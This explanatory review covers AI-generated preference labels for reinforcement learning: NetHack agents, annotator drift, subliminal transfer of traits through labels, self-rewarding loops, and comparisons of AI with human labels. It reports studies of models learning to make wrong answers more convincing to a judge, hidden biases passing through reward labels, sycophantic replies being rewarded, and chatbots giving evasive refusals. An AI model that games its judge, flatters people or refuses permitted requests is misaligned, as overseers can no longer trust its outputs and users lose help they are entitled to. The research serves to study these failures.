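This might be useful, since it removes the reward for easy kills once the agent has moved on to harder things. But it could also make the agent neglect a basic skill it still needs, and the designers didn't directly choose either outcome.

Rewards from ONI's lookup table are more stable. The annotator labels each caption only once, so a caption's reward can change at most once, from zero to the annotator's label. However, a wrong label stays in the table for the rest of the run.

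ONI's agents learned well with all three versions, so changes in the reward don't have to ruin training. The experiments don't measure how much the changes slow learning. To estimate this, researchers could save the final reward model and train a new agent on it from the beginning. If the new agent learned faster or ended with a better policy, the difference would give some idea of how much the changes had held back the original agent.

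### When the annotator changes

A labelling project can outlast the language model it started with. Companies update and retire their models, and a research team may switch to a cheaper or more capable one.

Suppose the old annotator prefers opening a door to killing a newt 80% of the time, but its replacement does so only 40% of the time. The old labels give a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of the door. The new ones give a gap of 0.41 in favour of the newt. With equal numbers of old and new labels, the door wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in its favour, which matches neither annotator. In a lookup table like ONI's, each caption would instead keep the label from whichever annotator labelled it first.

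The evidence here is mostly indirect. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with two sizes of Llama 3.1, the agents' performance didn't differ significantly, which suggests that some replacements are harmless. But Norman and colleagues found quite different position biases in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and rewording Motif's prompt completely changed what agents did on the oracle task. The training experiments each used one annotator or prompt throughout, so none shows what happens when the annotator changes partway through.

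A team can check for this by saving a fixed set of pairs and having the new annotator relabel them before adding any of its labels to the dataset. At the speed of Motif's original annotator, 1,000 pairs would take about 43 minutes of GPU time. Frequent disagreement with the old labels would be a reason to relabel the old data or keep the old annotator. But a preference can also affect labels in ways that are hard to see in a sample of pairs.

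### Traits that travel through labels

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard demonstration of such an effect. Researchers tell one language model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They train a second copy of the same original model on those numbers. The second model often starts naming owls as its favourite animal, although its new training data contains nothing about owls. But with the usual instruction to love an animal, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

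In that experiment, the first model writes the training data, so it has many opportunities to leave traces of its preference, but an annotator normally writes nothing that the other model sees. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference labels alone could carry a trait. An ordinary copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a second copy acted as the judge. The researchers measured how much the judge's probability for each list rose when they told it that it loved cats. They labelled the list with the largest increase as best and the one with the smallest as worst.

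They trained one model on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred texts without a separate reward model. On 82% of questions about favourite animals, the first model gave "cat" a higher probability than the second did. The figure was 96% for lions but only 52%, close to chance, for pandas.

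Magistrali and colleagues then repeated the process with the newly trained models. Over successive rounds, the effect grew for all three animals when the models learned to imitate the preferred lists, but shrank for all three with DPO. In their summary, they nonetheless describe the effect as growing.

The labelling method, which compares the judge's internal probabilities with those of a neutral copy, also differs from normal practice. Most annotators, including Motif's, choose between two texts. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two lists, the results were weak and inconsistent. When the judge had only been told to love cats, the model trained on its labels never preferred cats more than the model trained on the reversed labels did.

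In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied a setting closer to modern reinforcement learning. A small language model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and its reward for each list was the probability that a judge would have written the same list. The judge was a copy of the same model, either instructed to love a particular animal or trained further to prefer it. Each experiment compared two training runs whose judges preferred different animals.

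The model's preferences shifted clearly towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. These shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the model's answers rarely changed.

Kim and Choi also traced how the preference reached the scores. Among the invented words, judges favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, mentioning an animal made the judge favour larger or smaller ones. Telling the judge to hate the animal instead of love it mostly left this size preference unchanged, so much of it came from the animal's name being in the prompt. The scores therefore partly transmit a side effect of the prompt's wording, which has little to do with what the judge supposedly likes.

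The experiments that changed the judge are the most relevant to replacing an annotator. Kim and Choi tried judges from another model family and larger judges with 8 billion parameters, all told to prefer the same animal as the original judge. The new judges' scores still reflected that preference, but they favoured different lists from those the original judge favoured. The researchers detected no transfer in any individual experiment. Two annotators with the same stated preference can therefore reward different things, and a new version of an annotator could remove one hidden influence while introducing another.

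Training can also shift a trait away from the judge's preference. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end, the model's description of its own manner had clearly shifted in 6 of 12 experiments, four times towards the judge's preference and twice away from it. The largest effect on the model's choices between such descriptions was about one percentage point. This is weak evidence of danger in practice, but it shows that researchers can't always predict which way a trait will shift from the judge's preference alone.

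These effects matter mainly when the agent is itself a language model, since a NetHack agent has no favourite animal or way of speaking to change. A language model agent can also serve as its own annotator.

### When a model marks its own work

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a training loop in which one model both writes replies and judges them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 good replies written by people and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a reply. They kept an evaluation only if it ranked the replies in the same order as people had.

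The resulting model wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Yuan and colleagues averaged the scores, paired the best reply with the worst, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The new model then wrote and scored the replies for the next round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

Both rounds improved the model's replies, according to GPT-4. The second model beat the first in 55.5% of comparisons, lost 11.7%, and tied the rest. The third beat the second in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. The model also got better at judging replies, so each round had somewhat better labels than the one before. Most reward models can't improve this way because developers freeze them before training starts.

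The loop did not help with mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues think it mainly taught the model to use its existing knowledge better, and they expected the gains to level off eventually. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes two later developments. In one, the model judges its own judgements as well as its replies. In the other, which is aimed at mathematics, it evaluates individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer.

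A model's judgements can improve its replies only if they contain information that its usual replies don't already reflect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees and analyses a simple version of self-rewarding, in which the reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If a round of training fits this reward exactly, it squares the odds between any two replies. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. The odds start at 1.5 to 1 and reach about 25.6 to 1 after three rounds, so the model is then right 96% of the time. But if it starts with the right answer only 40% of the time, the same three rounds reduce its accuracy to 4%.

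The loop therefore strengthens whatever the model already favours. That helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right, but makes it more consistently wrong on the others.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how accurate the judgements need to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers, with the model judging its own answers as good or bad. They treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. At the start, the model agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of its answers. They then reversed some of the correct judgements and ran three rounds of training.

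| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Good answers before training | Good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 84.8% (no judgements reversed) | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| 80.6% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| 72.1% | 89.9% | 76.6% |
| 17.0% | 89.9% | 11.6% |

Reversing 15% of the correct judgements turned a small gain into a loss of more than 13 percentage points. Training became harmful at a different threshold for a smaller Llama model, so 80% isn't a general safety limit. GPT-5 may also have been wrong about some answers.

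Random labelling mistakes normally weaken a preference without reversing it, so it isn't obvious why the loss was so large. Zhu and colleagues reran the experiment with a frozen judge, a copy of the model that stayed the same while the original trained. The first round was the same in both versions. After that, at 72.1% initial agreement, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 with the frozen judge. At 17.0% initial agreement, it fell by another 48.8 points when the model kept judging itself and 6.0 with the frozen judge.

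Bad labels were therefore only a small part of the damage at the milder level. Training on them made the model a worse judge, so its labels in the next round were worse. If the judgements start out slightly less accurate, the loop that improved both skills for Yuan and colleagues can ruin them.

### Fresh labels from a fixed judge

A frozen annotator can keep labelling new behaviour, so the reward can be updated without the judge deteriorating. In ONI, for example, the captions come from the current agent, while Llama 3.1, which labels them, stays the same throughout. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they trained a language model for helpfulness on ratings from a fixed copy of its starting version. People preferred the trained model's replies to the baseline's 66% of the time, so a model can learn from its own judgement without changing the judge.

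But freezing the judge gives up the main attraction of the loop that Yuan and colleagues proposed, because a frozen judge can't improve. Zhu and colleagues describe Co-rewarding, an intermediate method that can take its rewards from a slowly updated copy of the model. Their own method keeps a single model but removes the part of each training update that would affect its judgements most. They report that this made training more robust when they tried to disrupt it.

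Freezing the judge also leaves its existing weaknesses in place. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts about whether the model's answers seemed correct. Over two rounds, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%. When the judge had to solve each problem before seeing the model's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. The model still didn't get noticeably better at the problems, but it no longer earned rewards for making wrong answers more convincing. This method only works for questions that the judge can answer by itself, so it wouldn't help Llama decide whether a hidden passage is better than a dead newt.

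Redesigning the reward model helps less if the labels remain biased. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) trained several reward models on preference data that favoured replies containing the term "AI". Three of the designs were meant to resist such flaws, but all the models learned the bias, and one of those three chose the reply with "AI" in 96.8% of test pairs. Four reward models trained on other data usually chose the reply without "AI". But when they scored replies generated by a language model, all four gave higher average scores to the biased ones. An outside judge without the bias may therefore still reward it, perhaps because the biased replies are better in other ways.

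Human labels are another kind of reference point. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many systems that use AI feedback still include some human supervision to maintain quality. Yuan and colleagues used human data only at the start of their loop, so later rounds could move away from it. Lee and colleagues found that mixing human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone, but they tested the quality of the final model, not whether a few human labels in each round would prevent drift.

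Human labels can at least help detect drift. If people label 500 pairs at each stage of training, a fall in the annotator's agreement with them from 85% to 78% is unlikely to be chance. The pairs need to come from the agent's current behaviour, because old pairs can't reveal mistakes about events the agent has only just learned to reach. But new pairs may also be harder to judge, so someone has to read the disagreements before deciding that the annotator has got worse.

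## Whether AI feedback can replace human feedback

"Replacing human feedback" can mean several things. A team that uses 500 human labels to check thousands of AI labels has replaced most of the human labelling, but it still treats human judgement as the standard. Some researchers hope to go further.

The modest version of replacing human feedback with AI feedback is to get labels that people could have produced, for less money. The AI labels are good enough if they train as good a model as human labels would. A more ambitious version is to label things that people can't, because there are too many or they are too hard to judge. In the most ambitious version, the AI's judgement defines what counts as good, and nobody checks it against human opinion.

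Motif uses AI feedback mainly to save human labor. Any NetHack player could label its 500,000 pairs, but at ten seconds per pair the work would take about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. ONI labels captions faster than a person could, though a person could easily judge each one. Neither system relies much on the language model for values, because the game defines winning and a person writes the prompt. Motif shows that AI labels are useful, but not that they are as good as human ones, because Klissarov and colleagues didn't train an agent on labels from NetHack players. The direct comparisons between AI and human feedback come from work on chatbots and text summaries.

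### The first comparisons

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained one chatbot on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, and another on human comparisons of both. Crowdworkers who compared the two found the chatbot trained partly on AI comparisons less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The other often gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

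The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human labels. The crowdworkers who supplied them were asked only to choose the more harmless reply, which probably led them to favour evasion. The crowdworkers who judged the finished chatbots were instead told that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections. Some of the advantage of AI labels may therefore have come from better instructions, although being able to change an AI annotator's instructions without hiring anyone again is a real benefit.

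Too much training on the AI labels also made the chatbot overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies.

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2023. They took pairs of texts that humans had already labeled, had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 label the same pairs, and trained two copies of a much smaller PaLM 2 model, one on each set of labels. Human raters then ranked the models' outputs, with three raters for each of about 2,000 items.

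| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human labels in the table are not statistically significant. On a third task, raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels, and 64% from the starting model.

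Length accounts for much of the improvement in the summaries. Both trained models wrote summaries of just over 160 characters on average, compared with 132 for the starting model, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. When Lee and colleagues adjusted statistically for length, the win rate against the starting model fell to 59% for the model trained on AI labels and 61% for the one trained on human labels. Each model lost more than half of its margin above 50%, but the two still performed about equally well.

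Equal performance is a little surprising, because the reward models trained on human labels better predicted new human preferences. They were right 79.3% of the time on summaries and 76.0% on helpful replies, against 74.2% and 67.8% for those trained on AI labels. Some of the extra accuracy may reflect habits particular to that group of annotators, which wouldn't help much when other people judged the final replies. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how useful it is, and that researchers need to train a language model with it and have people evaluate the result.

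### The stronger-teacher objection

Chatbot developers usually train a model first to imitate good replies written by people or by another model, the teacher (supervised fine-tuning), and then to learn from preferences between replies. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many open projects used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the annotator that supplied the preferences. The second step might therefore have helped only because it was the first to use GPT-4.

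Researchers tested this by training several base models on the same prompts in different ways. One version imitated GPT-3.5's replies to all the prompts. Another imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. For most of the base models, the second version's win rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first's. But a third version, which only imitated GPT-4's replies, did as well as the second or better in every case. When GPT-4 provided both the replies to imitate and the preferences, learning from the preferences added little or nothing. The results were much the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

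The test should have favoured learning from preferences, because the same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and judged the final replies. Sharma and colleagues suggest that imitation won because learning from preferences is limited by the quality of the replies being compared. Suppose the possible replies to a question are ranked from worst to best. A weak model usually writes replies around the 40th percentile, while its teacher writes replies around the 80th. If the annotator compares only the weak model's replies, it can steer the model towards the best of them, but few are as good as the teacher's typical reply. Imitating the teacher brings the model directly to that level.

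The earlier results of Lee and colleagues show that a stronger annotator isn't always necessary. When the annotator was the same size as the model being trained, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. But the starting model had learned from weak examples, which were summaries written by Reddit users. Raters preferred summaries from the model trained on the large annotator's labels to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. The comparison didn't include a model trained to imitate PaLM 2's summaries, which would have been a stronger baseline.

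Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, and they may not bother to write the kind of answer they would prefer to read. A model can therefore learn something from human preferences that it doesn't learn from human-written answers.

Comparing two replies can be more expensive for a language model than writing them, because it has to read both first. In a more recent project by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, writing the conversations for a chatbot dataset cost $15.56 and judging the replies cost $1,052.67. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, but even one vote per pair would have cost about $33, twice as much as the writing.

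The objection matters less for Motif. Llama 2 could judge NetHack messages, but language models made no progress when they had to choose the actions, so they couldn't provide good play for an agent to imitate. AI preferences are more useful when the annotator can recognise good behaviour that it can't produce.

### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), the project that spent $15.56 on writing, compares human and AI data at equal cost. The researchers estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. An AI-made pair, including writing the texts, costs about one cent for helpful replies and two cents for summaries. For $1,000, a team can buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 AI-made pairs of helpful replies.

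They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data bought with different budgets. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies, then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A separate language model judged how often each trained model's answers beat reference answers from a test set.

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the AI-made data did as well as or better than every source of human data. Training on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, which cost $13,000, beat the best result with AI-made data on helpful replies for two of the three models, but it didn't on summaries for any of them. A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Before this training, Qwen 2.5's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 human-labelled pairs, the figure fell to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

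Most of the benefit of AI-made data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and more data sometimes made a model worse. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo 3's win rate on helpful replies dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

AI-made data worked better than human-labelled data for summaries, and not only because there was more of it. The first $100 bought about 5,200 AI-made pairs, which produced most of the improvement, while 10,000 human-labelled pairs did not match the best AI-made result.

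But the two kinds of data contained different texts as well as different labels. A version of Llama already trained as an assistant wrote the replies in the AI-made pairs, so the three models were partly learning to imitate it, and the stronger-teacher objection applies here too. The experiment shows that AI-written texts and AI labels together are good value, but it can't show that an AI judges texts better than a person does. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by having an AI and people label the same texts, and found no clear difference on summaries or helpful replies.

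The final judge was also a language model, so it might be biased toward text written by another language model. To check it, Banerjee and colleagues had two of the researchers label 50 comparisons for each task. The judge's choices matched the two researchers' labels 72% and 76% of the time on helpful replies, and 78% and 66% on summaries. The researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpful replies and 60% on summaries, so the judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. But 100 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

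### The trouble with human labels

People often disagree about which text is better. Lee and colleagues cite agreement of 73% to 77% between annotators of summaries, and Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% for an earlier set of helpful replies. Suppose every pair has a better option, and each person independently picks it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 75% of the time, p is about 0.85, so even a perfect annotator would match a given person's labels only about 85% of the time. If they agree 63% of the time, a perfect annotator would match only about 76% of the labels. Some of an AI annotator's apparent mistakes can therefore be errors in the human labels.

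Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because people want different things. Boredom probably causes some of it too, since anyone who had to compare half a million messages would eventually stop reading carefully.

People can also agree on a wrong judgment. Banerjee and colleagues cite research in which an assertive style swayed human annotators, and the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to ChatGPT's sycophantic update in 2025 rewarded agreeable replies. Lee and colleagues noticed when reading their models' summaries that the model trained on human labels sometimes made up plausible details, such as an author's age, when the model trained on AI labels did not. The model trained on AI labels had other faults, including run-on sentences. These are only impressions, since a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality.

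Human data varies widely in quality. One widely used dataset takes its preferences from Reddit scores, on the assumption that a comment is better if it outscored an earlier one on the same post. In the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues, all three models were worse after training on this dataset than before. Reddit scores also reward jokes and early posting, so the preferences may be poor. But Lee and colleagues found that AI labels didn't produce a meaningful improvement on this dataset either, once they had corrected for length. Forum comments may be bad examples for a chatbot, regardless of who or what labels them.

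All these studies measure success by human preference, or by a language model that stands in for it. They can show whether AI labels work as well as human ones on tasks that people can judge, but not whether AI labels would be better where people judge badly, because a model that was right when most people were wrong would lose the comparison.

### Human judgement at second hand

AI annotators also get much of their judgement from people. Motif used the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had tuned on human preferences between replies. Those preferences therefore had some indirect influence on the rewards agents got in NetHack, such as the reward for opening a door.

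Some AI annotators depend on human feedback more directly than others. Bai and colleagues used a model trained on human preferences when they wanted written reasoning before each label. For other labels, they used a model trained only to predict text. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 annotators that had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. So an annotator can give useful labels without being tuned on human preferences, although it still learned from text that people wrote.

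In one view, the main attraction of AI feedback is that a language model can apply what people have written to situations they never saw. People have written a great deal about pets, locked doors and dangerous food, so the model can judge a new game message about kicking a kitten without anyone writing a rule against it. This also helps explain why a label costs only one cent. That price covers running the annotator, and someone else has already paid for the human work that made its judgement useful.

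One objection to replacing human feedback with AI feedback is that it hides whose judgement counts. Researchers who hire annotators can find out who they are and what instructions they received, but a downloaded chat model reflects the combined effect of annotators the researchers never met, who followed another company's instructions for another purpose. A preference for cautious, polite replies may be reasonable in a chatbot but a poor guide for training an agent to fight enemies such as jackals.

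Bai and colleagues argue that AI feedback can make training more transparent, because the goals are written as a short list of principles that anyone can read, instead of being spread across tens of thousands of human labels that nobody could summarize. They acknowledge that they picked their 16 principles for choosing between replies in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a wider group of people should revise them. A written list makes it easier to argue about the goals, but it doesn't show how the AI annotator interprets a word such as "ethical", which depends on its earlier training.

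Inherited judgement also makes mistakes more likely to coincide, because one model mostly repeats its own mistakes, while different people make partly different ones. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, about 92% of the judge's 32 votes on a typical pair of helpful replies favoured the same reply, so the extra votes added little independent judgement.

Shared bias also affects evaluation. The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how language models, which made preference labels cheaper, also came to be used to test finished models. If the model that labels the training data and the model that judges the result both overrate confident answers, training will make answers more confident and the test will record an improvement. Using models from different companies helps only if those models don't share the bias. Tests with human raters are a better safeguard,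 although people may share it too.

An AI annotator's preferences mostly reflect what other people wrote or preferred, filtered through a developer's choices, so AI feedback is unlikely to be a source of independent values. When the annotator disagrees with a person, it may still be right, for instance because it draws on more factual information, but its answer can't settle a dispute about what people ought to value.

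### Asking people about the doubtful cases

Simply adding human labels to AI labels has not worked well. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both kinds of label for summaries. The resulting model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and AI-made data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. On average, the mixtures didn't beat the better source alone. In summaries by Llama 3.1, for example, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for AI-made data alone.

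Neither study directed the human effort towards the annotator's mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *RLTHF*. They had GPT-4o label all the pairs and trained a reward model on those labels. They then compared each label with the reward model's scores. If GPT-4o preferred reply A to reply B, but the reward model gave A 0.2 and B 1.5, the label went against the pattern in the rest of the data and was probably wrong.

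The researchers reversed the labels that clashed most strongly with the pattern and asked people to label the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each duplicated several times to give it more weight, and the AI labels that seemed most reliable. They repeated this for several rounds. After people had labelled 6% of the chatbot data, agreement with human preferences on test pairs had risen from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7% of the data. Without any new human labels, five rounds left agreement at about 75%.

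The researchers used the improved reward models to label the full datasets and trained language models on the results. The table gives each model's win rate against its starting point, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used in training | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
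| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs clearly helped with chatbot replies, where GPT-4o's labels alone gave no improvement over the starting model. The gains on summaries were smaller. Oddly, a few human labels beat a complete set from the same datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method leaving out noisy pairs. They could have cleaned the human-only data in the same way to test whether the AI labels contributed anything more.

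The method can also miss mistakes that are part of the annotator's usual pattern, because it looks for labels that disagree with that pattern. If GPT-4o nearly always preferred the longer reply, the reward model would learn the same preference. The few correct labels in favour of shorter replies would then look suspicious, and the method might reverse them. Xu and colleagues guard against a badly mistaken annotator by having people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data and may be too small to reveal a modest bias.

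### Audits and written rubrics

A random sample can reveal biases that a search for unusual labels would miss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem of having a few human labels and many more AI labels. It defines bias as any difference between the probability that a person prefers a given reply and the probability that the AI does.

A small audit can sometimes correct such a bias. Suppose an AI annotator chooses the longer reply in 70% of 100,000 pairs. Researchers pick 500 of these pairs at random and ask people to label them. On this sample, the AI chooses the longer reply 72% of the time and people choose it 60% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. The best estimate of how often people would choose the longer reply across all the pairs is therefore 70 − 12 = 58%. If the AI and the people disagree on a fifth of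 the sample, the margin of error is about 4 points. Using the AI's labels alone would give a more precise estimate, but it would be about 12 points too high.

This corrects an average, but training needs a good label for each pair. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical overview, recent work also proves conditions under which researchers can recover human preferences from many biased AI labels and a small set of good human ones. Such a correction requires a representative human sample. Labels from office workers in one country, for example, can't correct an AI annotator to match everyone else's preferences.

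People can also contribute by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer that a language model can use to score each answer. The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't check. Motif's hint about monsters, gold and stairs is a very short rubric. A rubric is easy to revise, but the result still depends on how the language model applies it.

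*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a separate written specification for each prompt. In a small test, human and AI judges compared the trained model with the original without knowing which was which. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%, with the rest tied. The human majority preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%.

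The AI judges seem to favour the trained model more than the human judges do, mostly because they called fewer ties. Excluding ties, the trained model won 83% of the AI verdicts and 85% of the human ones. The AI judges were good at telling which model was better overall, but they saw differences where people saw none. The human judges weren't experts, so they may have missed real differences. Still, the pattern fits the MT-Bench results, where AI judges also seemed worse at recognising ties than at picking winners.

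### How developers divide the work

Developers more often report combining human and AI feedback than replacing human feedback entirely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a family of reward models trained on data that people and AI systems curated together. Its developers note that machines labelled most of the usual tests for reward models, so they also compared their models with human judgements on a private test set. Agreement was 71.0% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 75.6% for the 4 billion model and 81.2% for the 8 billion model. Language models trained with the new reward models also performed better than those trained with an older one.

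Bai and colleagues, who did much to popularize AI feedback, wrote that they wanted less human supervision, of higher quality and easier to inspect, but didn't want to remove it entirely. They also noted that AI supervision can keep up with more capable systems only if the supervisor becomes more capable too and continues to share its developers' goals. Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased model could do serious harm.
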